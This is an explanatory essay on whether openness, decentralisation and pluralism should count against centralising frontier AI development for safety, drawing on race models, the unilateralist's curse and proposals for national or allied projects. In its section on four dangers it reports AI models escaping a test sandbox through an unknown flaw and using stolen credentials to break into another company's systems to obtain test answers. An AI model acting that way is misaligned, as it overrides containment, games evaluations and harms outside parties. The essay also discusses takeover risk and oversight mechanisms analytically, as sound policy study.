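# Should pluralism and decentralisation count against centralising AI development for safety?

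## What is being weighed against what?

Two open letters on artificial intelligence came out four days apart in late July 2026. In *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a group of technology companies urged American policymakers to take steps that included "keeping the frontier plural". In "Pacing the Frontier", employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing frontier AI development if needed. More than 1,200 people had signed it within about a day, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

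The letters do not contradict each other, and neither proposes a single government project. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, lists OpenAI among the later signatories of the companies' letter and OpenAI's chief scientist among the signatories of the other. But the letters are motivated by different fears, which are reasons to want different futures.

"The frontier" means the most capable AI models in existence and the work of surpassing them. Companies at the frontier are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at least as capable as skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person or human organisation at nearly everything. It could come soon after AGI, because progress may become very fast once AI does the work of improving AI. This is usually called an intelligence explosion. Nolan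 reports that Anthropic warned in June 2026 that its models already wrote the large majority of the new code in its codebase.

Some people see this prospect as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of what the future could hold. A number of them conclude that competing companies should not be running the process at all. They want one government, or several together, to centralise the work, then slow, guard and supervise it. Their critics answer that this gives up an open society with many independent centres of power, and could itself cause a permanent disaster. How much weight do pluralism and decentralisation deserve against whatever safety centralisation would provide? Does the answer change for someone who thinks extinction is likely rather than remote?

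### Degrees of centralisation

Centralisation here means reducing the number of independent projects that build the most capable AI, in the extreme case to one. Consolidation under governments means that a state or group of states owns or directs the remaining project. At least six arrangements are worth distinguishing, though people often argue as if the only choice were between a free market and a new Manhattan Project, named after the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. The six are listed below from least to most centralised.

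1. Safety rules for many firms. The law tells every developer which tests to run or which incidents to report, and leaves each of them free to build. The lead sponsors of three American state laws on frontier AI defended this approach in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), after reports of AI agents hacking real companies.

2. Licensing. A developer must obtain permission before it trains a model above a certain size or puts one on the market, much as a drug company needs approval for a medicine.

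3. Close state direction of private firms. The firms keep their shareholders, but officials sit on their boards, approve their executives or decide who may buy their products. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points to defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin. They are private property, yet the US government is their main customer, posts its own staff in their plants and can force them to put its orders first.

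4. One national project. The state takes over the leading laboratories, or builds its own and closes the rest. The idea has open advocates, among them Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, and open opponents: R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues against central management as well as public ownership.

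5. One multilateral project. Several states own and govern the work jointly. The usual models are CERN, the European physics laboratory, and Intelsat, the treaty organisation that built a global satellite network and gave its members votes roughly in proportion to their investment. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) prefers Intelsat, on the ground that the main uses of AGI will probably be commercial rather than military or scientific.

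6. A world authority. Every state able to build advanced AI gives up the right to do so alone, and some body has the power to enforce this everywhere.

The options on the list differ in the number of projects and the degree of state control, and these do not vary together. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, treats them separately. They call AI development centralised only when a single project does the pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast quantities of text and other data. This definition excludes rules that enforce good safety practice. It also excludes an office that must approve every new training run, because several projects can go on training under it. Hadshar and Davidson define centralisation this narrowly because they worry most about one organisation having sole control of an extremely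 powerful technology. An office that licenses five developers does not create such an organisation, and neither does heavy government involvement by itself, since a state can work through contracts and partnerships with several firms at once.

Licensing can still lead to centralisation. As Bostrom points out, a government could outlaw unlicensed projects and then license exactly one company. Even if that company were publicly traded and had shareholders on every continent, it would meet the narrow definition as fully as a state laboratory would. A multilateral project might not meet it. Founding a "CERN for AGI" would not close any company or national programme, and the Soviet Union responded to Intelsat by setting up its own satellite system, Intersputnik. A joint project centralises the field only if its members also agree to shut down all other projects.

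American policy in 2026 is hard to place on this scale. The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June gives the government access to certain new models up to 30 days before their wider release, but only if the developer volunteers (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). The order imposes no mandatory licence (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026), so formally it falls short of the second degree. Yet in the same two months, Nolan reports, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of another and split it into restricted tiers after officials judged its capabilities similar. By October, Conner (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026) was describing the result as a "de facto" licensing system,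 under a framework whose text the administration had not published.

*Soft Nationalization* (2024), by the research group Convergence Analysis, had predicted something close to this. It lists thirteen sets of policy levers, from reporting duties to a single federal agency that absorbs the key laboratories. It forecasts that the US government will use them one after another as its security worries grow, with outright ownership as a last resort. If that is right, the government may never make a distinct decision to centralise. Each step would then raise the question of how much pluralism is worth, even though it would look too small to do so.

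### The singleton

The most centralised outcome is a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or a moral code that enough people followed and enforced on the rest.

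All singletons can solve global coordination problems. Independent powers can slide into an arms race that every one of them would rather avoid, and a singleton can forbid it. But if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. Bostrom lists the forces that correct a badly run state today: competitors overtake it, its people emigrate, foreign inventions reach it, and happier neighbours give its reformers a model. None of these would work on a bad singleton, because there would be no societies outside it. With good enough surveillance, it might also last forever. That is the extreme case of lock-in, in which a state of affairs, good or bad, becomes practically impossible to reverse.

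A single AI project is not yet a singleton. A national project is still limited by rivals abroad and, at home, by courts, voters and an army that it does not command. The worry is that a project that alone possessed superintelligence could remove these limits one by one.

### Openness, decentralisation and pluralism

Critics of consolidation defend several goods and often conflate them. Openness is public access to AI research, methods and models, including the freedom to inspect and change them. It usually takes the form of open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download, run and modify. Decentralisation is the spread of capability and decision-making across many independent actors. Pluralism is the condition, and the ideal, of many ways of life and centres of power coexisting with none able to dictate to the rest.

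A sole developer could still be open, since it could publish its models. Hadshar and Davidson sketch a milder version, in which a single project may do only pre-training and safety testing, and must share models close to its best with private companies that adapt and sell them. Access would be wide, though everyone would depend on one trainer. Development can also be somewhat decentralised with very little openness, as when half a dozen firms compete fiercely but keep every parameter secret.

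It also matters which layer of the industry one looks at. Thousands of organisations might run their own copies of open-weight models on chips from one supplier; in 2024 *Soft Nationalization* put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 80%. (Nvidia signed the letter about keeping the frontier plural.)

Pluralism is harder to pin down, because part of it can survive under a single power. Bostrom observes that a singleton need not be monolithic and could contain a great variety of people and groups who pursue their own ends, as a liberal democracy does. On the definition above, that is only half of pluralism, because one agency could still dictate to all of them, even if it chooses not to. A reliable constitution may satisfy someone who cares mainly about variety, but not someone who objects to any agency having that power. These two people can agree on every fact about AI and still disagree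 about consolidation. Independence does not guarantee variety either. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same values, Bostrom would count them together as a singleton, even if none had conquered another.

### Four dangers

"Safety" is as loose a word as "openness". It covers at least four dangers, and centralisation reduces some of them while increasing others.

Loss of control means AI systems pursuing aims of their own that people can no longer correct. An early, limited sign of this came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment. The models found a previously unknown software flaw that let them reach the internet, and used stolen credentials to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test they were taking. Nolan reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the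 intrusion on its own, before OpenAI had connected it with its testing. The episode is good evidence that current models can escape confinement, but much weaker evidence that they have lasting aims, since cheating on a test is a narrow, short-term aim.

Misuse means people using AI to do great harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The AI may be working exactly as its users intend. The danger grows with the number of people who can use a sufficiently capable model, whether they downloaded it, bought access to it or stole it.

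War between states is a danger even if every model follows instructions and every owner obeys the law. A government that expects its rival to reach superintelligence first has a motive to attack or obstruct it. Hadshar and Davidson mention a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, on which the world's supply of advanced chips depends, as one conceivable response to a centralised American project. Racing is a danger even without war. States and companies that race cut safety work to reach a capability first, which makes loss of control more likely.

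Power concentration means a small group gaining so much power that nobody else can check it. The group might be a company's leadership, a faction of a government, or officers with an AI system that secretly obeys them. At worst, it ends in a permanent dictatorship.

Having fewer projects would plausibly reduce the risks of loss of control and misuse somewhat, because there would be fewer rivals to race against and fewer targets for theft. It would also leave more power with whoever controls the remaining projects. The effect on the risk of war is unclear, because consolidation in one country may calm its rivals or alarm them. Concentration of power is a safety concern as well as a political one. A permanent world dictatorship could lose most of what the future might have held, so its possibility is an existential risk by the definition given earlier. Part of the dispute therefore weighs one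 existential risk against another, and probabilities could in principle settle that part. The rest weighs a risk of catastrophe against fairness, freedom and variety, which people would value even without any gain in safety.

### The industry that consolidation would replace

Any loss from consolidation has to be measured against the current situation. As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead a small group of companies at the frontier, and open-weight models are some months behind. Bostrom writes that, as of 2025, no national government or international organisation was publicly known to run a frontier project. The alternative to state control is therefore an oligopoly. Frontier capability is not spread among millions of citizens, and it would not become so if governments simply did not intervene.

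An advocate of consolidation can fairly say that centralising AI development sacrifices less pluralism if the world already has only a handful of centres of power. A critic can reply that the last step, from two projects to one, may matter most, because while there are two, each has the skill to expose the other's misconduct and a commercial reason to sell good AI to everyone else. This doesn't mean that more projects are always better, since someone could consistently think two projects better than either one or six.

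A government project would still give only a minority of people control of the technology. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's population, so a national project there would exclude the other 95.8% from ownership and influence, even on Bostrom's generous assumption that American democracy kept full control of it. Foreigners with money can at least buy shares in a listed company.

The oligopoly may not last. An intelligence explosion could put the leading company so far ahead that no rival could catch up, and then private development would also end in a single project. Hadshar and Davidson think that outside oversight, cheap access to models near the leader's best, and forced sales of somewhat weaker models to its rivals could make this very unlikely. A government would have to impose most of these measures, so even keeping many projects going would require a fairly strong state.

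## What safety would consolidation under governments buy?

A state strong enough to keep several AI projects in business could also close all but one of them. Some arguments for doing so predate most of today's frontier companies. The simplest depends only on people making mistakes, so it applies even if developers mean well and aren't competing.

### More builders, more mistakes

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group of scientists who have accidentally made a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery might help vaccine research or help someone build a weapon. Each scientist cares only about the common good and can publish alone. Their estimates of the consequences err in both directions, but the errors do not cancel out, because publication needs only one person who overrates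 its benefits. The most optimistic scientist therefore decides for everybody, a problem called the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose that each of n actors independently has a probability p of mistaking a harmful action for a good one. All of them refrain with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one goes ahead with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, the chance of a blunder is 4.9% with five actors and 63% with a hundred. Bostrom and colleagues use a higher error rate in their example, about 16% per actor, which makes the chance of a blunder about 50% with only four actors.

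For AI, the harmful action might be training a model that its builders wrongly believe they can control, or publishing the parameters of a model that helps people make weapons. The formula supports full consolidation less strongly than partial consolidation. At p = 1%, going from a hundred actors to five removes 58 percentage points of risk, and going from five to one removes only four more. Since only a handful of companies are at the frontier already, the larger reduction is mainly relevant to how widely a dangerous model spreads, and much less to whether the leading companies should merge.

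An advocate of merger can answer that companies face such a decision with every new model. If each decision carries a 1% chance of error, five companies that each make twenty have a 63% chance of at least one error between them, while a single project that makes twenty has an 18% chance. This gain depends on the single project being as careful as the companies it replaced, and it disappears if the project errs in 5% of its decisions. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. Frontier companies hire from the same pool and use similar methods, so a flaw that one misses may well escape the others. To that extent, five companies are less dangerous than the calculation implies, and merging them would reduce the risk by less.

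The reverse of the curse occurs when an action needs everyone's consent, because a single mistaken objector can then block it. Bostrom and colleagues give the vetoes of the UN Security Council as an example. In a multilateral AI project, if ten member states had to agree unanimously before halting a training run, and each independently had a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, they would fail to make a necessary halt 40% of the time. A rule that let any member halt the run would avoid this but would also lead to needless halts.

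Bostrom and colleagues think the unilateralist's curse can be lifted without a central authority. They propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation make themselves less likely to act alone. One way is to ask what the action is probably worth given that everybody else has considered it and declined. Sensible bidders at an auction bid less than their own estimate for a similar reason, because the winner tends to be whoever overestimated most. In one worked case, an actor on its own should proceed whenever it estimates the benefit to be above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 with two actors and to 1 with four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* complains that people wrongly treat the curse as a collective action problem for agents of every kind, including those who reason this way. But the remedy requires actors to recognise the situation, have a rough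 idea of how many others could act, and care more about the common good than about beating a competitor.

The same arithmetic favours having several laboratories when the action is a good one. If each of five laboratories has an independent 30% chance of publishing an embarrassing flaw in a widely used safety method, there is an 83% chance that the public will hear of it, compared with 30% if there is only one laboratory. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends the claim in its title and remarks that people cite the curse especially when they want to stop somebody else.

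### Racing

Rivals may knowingly take these risks, which well-meaning actors take by mistake. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this, which people still cite as a reason for wanting fewer projects.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is random, with every value between 0 and a maximum μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success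 as no better than a disaster.

The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution raises a team's score by at most one point. If capabilities range up to 10, that point will seldom change the winner, but if they range only up to 0.5, a team can overcome any disadvantage in skill by dropping its precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no team can gain by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs. When teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk of disaster of ε. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en), so the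 probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), falling to zero once μ is at least en.

They also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 2, their three formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 60% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
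| Only their own | 67% | 33% | 44% | 19% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 42% | 45% | 23% |

Cutting the number of teams from five to two lowers the risk in every row, and so does halving the enmity among five teams. When everybody's capability is known, halving the enmity leaves a risk of 45%, close to the 42% left by cutting the number of teams. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, but also building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims.

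Surprisingly, teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take more risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has reason to cut corners. Knowing rivals' capabilities as well as one's own can raise or lower the risk. It can lower the risk when skill counts for little and enmity is low. With two teams and both μ (the importance of skill) and e (enmity) at 0.5, the risk is 67% when teams know everyone's capabilities and 78% when they know only their own. The safety of ignorance is a reason against having laboratories publish how capable their models are, but Armstrong and colleagues observe that secrecy makes trust and agreements harder to build.

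The rule that fewer teams are safer also has an exception, when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

Two features of the model limit what it can show about consolidation. First, it assumes that each team knows exactly how much danger it is accepting and that disasters happen only when a team skips a precaution to save time, so a team without rivals would take every precaution and be perfectly safe. Real builders may not know which precautions work, even if they have no competitors. Second, n has to count every serious team in the world. Merging the American companies would leave a Chinese competitor, and there would probably be more enmity between the two remaining teams than there had been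 among the companies.

In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (Toner 2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, cites the model as an example of the assumption, widespread and long unquestioned among people who work on AI safety, that fewer leading projects are better. She does not deny that a small number of projects would coordinate more easily and be easier to oversee, but she objects that people treated these advantages as settling the question.

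### A technology that anyone could misuse

Consolidation might also keep a dangerous capability away from the few people who would use it to kill. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the most general version of this argument. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

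Bostrom illustrates a black ball by imagining that nuclear bombs could be made from just glass, metal and a battery. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city and could not be deterred, a world of eight billion people would contain 8,000 of them. Banning the research would fail, because the secret would leak or others would rediscover it.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that some level of technology makes devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade. Since motives are hard to change,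 he looks to preventive policing good enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction, and to global governance strong enough to make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict.

He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a device around the neck that sends video and sound to computers for analysis. It would cost $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world GDP in total.

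If AI were a black ball, consolidating it in one country would not be enough. Bostrom argues that if a single malicious act could kill billions, the world could not tolerate even one state without the necessary controls. His argument therefore leads towards a world authority, the most centralised option, rather than a national project or an alliance of democracies. For less extreme dangers, he suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody else needs to own a DNA synthesis machine. The equivalent for AI would be to run dangerous models only in guarded data centres, which several competing companies could do.

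Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says the hypothesis supports surveillance and global governance roughly in proportion to how probable it is. He also warns that despots could use the same tools against rebels, that intolerant majorities could use them against dissenters, and that a world government, like any singleton, could go bad permanently. Critics sometimes miss his qualifications. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of the hypothesis, objects that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only for a particular kind of black ball, a biological one that would let a single attacker kill billions. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, instead doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable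 in this way, and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

Toner calls the paper probably her least favourite on existential risk, and she gives three replies to people who ask what she would do about black balls instead. First, she says that if black balls exist, humanity is probably doomed anyway. Second, she thinks people in AI safety concentrate on remedies for black balls and seem not to care how bad those remedies would be in a world without any. Third, she argues that many technologies are probably dark grey, meaning their danger depends on how society handles them, so it is a mistake to treat them all as black in advance.

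The first part of this answer is hasty, because even a small chance of survival might be worth a great deal. The other two are stronger. People must choose a policy before they know the ball's colour, and universal surveillance would do harm whatever the colour turned out to be. Advanced AI also looks more like a dark grey ball than like the glass-and-battery bomb. A model that finds software flaws is more dangerous when nobody has patched the software, and a model that helps design viruses is more dangerous where any customer can order DNA without a check. Defences such as patching and DNA checks need a capable state, but they don't require limiting AI development to a single builder.

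### Two countries that would both rather wait

Even if the West fully consolidated its AI development, it would still be competing with China. Many people describe that contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present this view in *Against racing to AGI* in order to argue against it. In their illustration, two states that both refrain from racing get 3 points each, and two that both race get 2 each. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Both therefore race, although both would prefer that neither did. If those were the real payoffs, stopping the race would require an outside power to change them or the two projects to merge.

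The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, gives an example with a different structure. Suppose a government believes that the risk of human extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and only 10% if both hold back. If the rival will rush, the government has good reason to rush too, since it expects a lower risk and a better world if humanity survives. If the rival will wait, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, so waiting can be the better choice even for a selfish government.

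A government would have to want dominance very strongly to rush despite the risk of extinction. If it scores extinction as 0 and a world led by its own country as 1, rushing alone is worth 0.5. If both countries wait, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, so waiting is better as long as the shared world that follows is worth more than about 0.56. If the shared world is worth the average of a world led by its own country and a world led by the rival, the government should wait even if it scores the rival's world at only 0.12.

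The choice two states face over whether to race for AI resembles a stag hunt. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, while each can catch a hare alone, and each prefers the stag if he trusts the other to turn up. Similarly, the states are in a stable position if both wait or if both rush. They can move from rushing to waiting if each has justified confidence in the other's restraint. Inspections and treaties might supply that confidence while both keep their own laboratories, so they don't need a common owner. Carlsmith warns that a state may bring about a race by announcing that its rival will certainly race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that racing may be warranted against an opponent certain to race, but they think this certainty is implausible and believe that a state can influence what its opponent does.

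The weak point is what the governments believe about the risk. A government that puts the risk at 5% if it rushes alone and 1% if both wait would have to value a shared world at least 96% as much as winning alone before it preferred to wait. Carlsmith concedes that a player who thinks the risk unreal will rush and won't want an agreement, which makes the situation worse than a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Only evidence or compulsion would stop such a government from rushing. Merging Western companies would provide no means of compelling Beijing, and if the people running the merged project did not believe in the danger, Washington could become the unconvinced player.

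Competition within one country is easier to handle because a government with the power to impose rules already exists. Carlsmith thinks the law should require AI companies to make safety cases for their systems at least as detailed as those for nuclear plants and airliners, and should forbid them to proceed until a neutral third party has certified the case. He is fairly pessimistic about this, but more hopeful about it than about international restraint. He also points out that collective restraint between countries tends to centralise AI development, especially if it leaves room for safety research to continue. In a stag hunt, then, coordination need not begin with a merger, but it may still leave power less dispersed than before.

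### One Western project instead of several

In a Forethought study, Hadshar and Davidson ask whether there should be a single Western (by which they mostly mean American) AGI project. They compare one project with several on racing, security and the concentration of power.

A merger would end competition between American companies, though teams inside the merged project might still race each other. Hadshar and Davidson think the safety gain may be modest, because regulation could also restrain separate companies and competition sometimes improves safety. Companies scrutinise one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. They will also build safer products if customers want them and can tell which ones are safer.

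Centralisation could make the race with China safer or more dangerous. Pooling the country's computing power in one project might lengthen the United States' lead, which would give it more time to pause at the most dangerous stage, between human-level AI and superintelligence. But China might centralise in response, and might do it more efficiently. Bureaucracy or the loss of competing ideas might also slow the American project. And a government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it politically harder to pause, however large its lead.

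The main security risk is theft of a model's parameters. A single project would have fewer systems to defend, more money to defend them with, and better access to government protection. But it would be a more attractive target, and might draw serious attacks earlier, before its defences were ready. If it grew larger than the separate companies combined would have been, it could also have more employees and buildings for a spy to exploit. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that the parameters would be harder to steal, but that rivals would put more effort into stealing them. China has the skill and the motive to try hardest, so a merger would be more likely to keep the technology from less capable thieves than from China.

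They have little doubt that a merger would concentrate power. It would end the mutual scrutiny and competition for customers that rival projects provide, so everyone outside the project would have weaker AI relative to those inside. It would also bind the project more closely to the government, because a president can pay closer attention to one project than to five. All this would make an AI-assisted coup easier. Rules could require the project to sell access and submit to checks, but a government could reverse them, whereas a company that must sell to survive has less choice. They mention one situation in which a merger might disperse power. If separate companies would otherwise carry the United States so far ahead that it dominated the world, a slower merged project might leave China strong enough to balance it.

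Their firmest view is that it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad, and that nobody should be confident it would be good. Their tentative best guess is that it would be net bad, because it would concentrate power. They expect racing with China to intensify, and they think the government could both regulate separate companies and secure them. They also think the number of projects matters less than how well a single project is designed or how well several are regulated.

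They say they could be wrong if securing several companies proves impossible, regulation fails to slow those companies, China doesn't respond as expected, or someone finds reliable checks for a single project. Most importantly, they could be wrong about the balance between risks. They put the risk of an AI takeover caused by misalignment (an AI having different aims from those its makers intended) below 10%, which they describe as lower than many people's estimates. They had not modelled how a higher figure would change the result.

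When the study appeared, one reader argued that its whole verdict depends on a low estimate of the risk of AI takeover, since a concentration of power in human hands matters only if humans, and not the AI, end up holding the power. The arithmetic supports the general point. If centralising cut the risk of takeover by a fifth, it would lower the risk by two percentage points for someone who starts from 10%, and by ten for someone who starts from 50%. An added five-point risk of permanent dictatorship would outweigh the first reduction but not the second. Yet a high estimate does not by itself justify centralisation, because it magnifies whatever effect centralisation has on takeover, and Hadshar and Davidson doubt that centralisation would reduce the risk significantly. If a merger raised the risk by provoking China into racing harder, people with the highest estimates would have the most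 reason to oppose it.

Another reader gave a reason to think consolidation reduces risk. Each AGI project might produce a misaligned AI, and a single one could be catastrophic, so fewer projects are safer. This applies the arithmetic of the unilateralist's curse to AI. It also assumes that well-aligned AIs could not contain a misaligned one. If they could, having several independent projects would provide some insurance against one project's failure.

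Critics replied that several projects are only as secure as the least secure one, and that more projects mean more people who could leak. This is a good objection when the companies hold similar models, because a thief needs only one copy. It is weaker if the government imposes the same strict security standard on every company.

Commenters also questioned comparing one project with several at the same date, because if merging speeds up development, the merged project would have a more capable system by then. One critic proposed comparing them at the same level of capability, which a merged project would reach sooner and with less time for safety research. Others expected merging to slow progress severely. They argued over whether fusion research had stagnated because its funders settled on one design or because the physics was hard. Someone who wants more time should welcome a slow, bureaucratic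 project, as long as China's is no faster. Several readers also asked who would be in charge. People who argue for a single project tend to assume its managers would take the danger seriously, but a government might appoint people who don't.

### What advocates would build

Some proposals are designed to answer these objections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a partnership in which the United States government, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies would train the most advanced models together. Belfield finds the closest precedent in the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and a group of allies who share the cost. He discusses the partnership alongside domestic regulation, an international inspection agency, and an agreement to sell advanced chips only to countries that regulate AI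 properly.

Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding an adversarial race and resistance to misuse. It comes second to a national project for security, and last for feasibility. He ranks the national project, which many people treat as the default form of consolidation, below private companies on peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse, because one state with sole control would alarm its rivals and could turn the technology against democracy at home. These rankings are his judgements, and he does not claim that they settle the debate.

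The partnership would grow in five phases. The members would first agree on a pilot and order the next generation of chips in advance. They would then train one frontier model, with thorough testing and security strong enough to resist foreign spies. If that went well, they would pay for larger successors one at a time. Next, they would absorb the remaining private and national projects without banning them. Chipmakers would sell their best chips first, and perhaps exclusively, to the partnership, which would later pass its older chips and trained models to licensed companies. Finally, the partnership would offer China inspections and information to show that it was hiding nothing. Belfield considers the danger of espionage too great for China to join.

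Belfield admits that this would concentrate power further, from perhaps four projects to perhaps one, and might stifle different approaches to building AI. His main safeguard is that allies and companies could complain or leave. They would probably have no vote, since he expects the American government to make the decisions itself after notifying or consulting them. Their threat to leave matters while the project needs Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese factories and Canadian electricity. It would matter less as the project's own AI made those contributions easier to replace, which is when the allies would need it most. Belfield also warns that secrecy can hide mistakes from the people who would correct them, as when American fears of a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" encouraged the arms race with the Soviet Union.

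In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks what would make a single government project less dangerous if it came about, but takes no position on whether the United States should centralise. Drawing on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, she recommends seven features: channels for reporting dangerous capabilities, rules for pausing, a board with binding authority, independent auditing and risk monitoring, a body that follows rivals' progress and plans for crises, a programme to develop ways of verifying treaties, and limits on using AI to automate AI research.

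She expects a project to restrain itself partly through rules for pausing. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once, and increasingly senior people would have to approve extending the halt. The president could also order a halt. Before starting a large training run, using a new model inside the project or giving it wider permissions, the staff would have to give the board evidence that the step was acceptably safe. A supermajority of the board, made up of civilian technical experts with powers granted by Congress, would have to approve each step. The people who estimate the risk would be separate from those who manage it, and the analysts who track China would be separate from those building the AI, who have an interest in exaggerating how close China is. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several scientists on the Manhattan Project later blamed its haste on inflated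 estimates of German and Soviet progress.

A single project would have a clear advantage in applying such rules, because one set of thresholds would bind everyone in it. Companies that promise to stop at a danger threshold worry that a less careful competitor will overtake them, and she cites Anthropic's 2024 policy, which allowed the company to lower its safeguards if that happened. For a single project, the competitive pressure would come from abroad. She expects the project's main goal to be beating America's adversaries, but she also expects that following her rules would delay AGI, because nobody yet knows how to make a watertight safety case for a system much more capable than present ones. She asks the project's leaders to accept the delay and to keep open the option of abandoning the race. A president who had founded the project to win would be under strong pressure to overrule the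 board.

She treats concentration of power as largely outside her scope, although she wants the project to plan for an attempted coup by its own members. Most of her seven features would work without a merger. Five licensed companies could each have independent auditors and protected channels for dissent, and one board could judge the safety cases of all five.

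## Why value openness, decentralisation and pluralism?

If five licensed companies could follow most of the rules that Hastings-Woodhouse wants for a single project, merging them needs some further justification, because merging has drawbacks of its own. Some critics argue from results, saying that societies with many centres of decision use knowledge better and correct their rulers sooner. Others argue from principle, and their objections would hold even if a single authority governed well. Advanced AI could change the facts that the arguments from results depend on, but such changes are much less likely to overturn the arguments from principle.

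The reasons also support different demands. Someone may want many builders of frontier AI, wide access to it, or many independent political powers. A single project that sold access to its models could meet the demand for wide access without meeting the demand for many builders.

### Knowledge that nobody can collect

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) points out that no single mind ever has all the relevant information about resources and preferences. If one did, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of pure logic. Much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, for example that a machine is standing idle or a ship is about to sail half empty. Statisticians lose this knowledge when they compile their totals, because they have to lump together things that differ in location and quality. Hayek concludes that the "man on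 the spot" must make the decisions. He can learn what he needs to know about the rest of the economy from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise, though hardly any of them know the cause.

This argument supports wide access to AI more strongly than it supports having many builders. A hospital or a farm usually knows better than a ministry what it needs from a model, so it should be free to choose and adapt one. Pre-training a model depends on something closer to scientific knowledge. Hayek allows that a well-chosen body of experts may be best placed to command that kind of knowledge, though he adds that this only shifts the difficulty to choosing the experts. If a single trainer let anyone buy and modify its models, most local knowledge would still be used, but the knowledge of researchers whose ideas the project's managers rejected would go unused.

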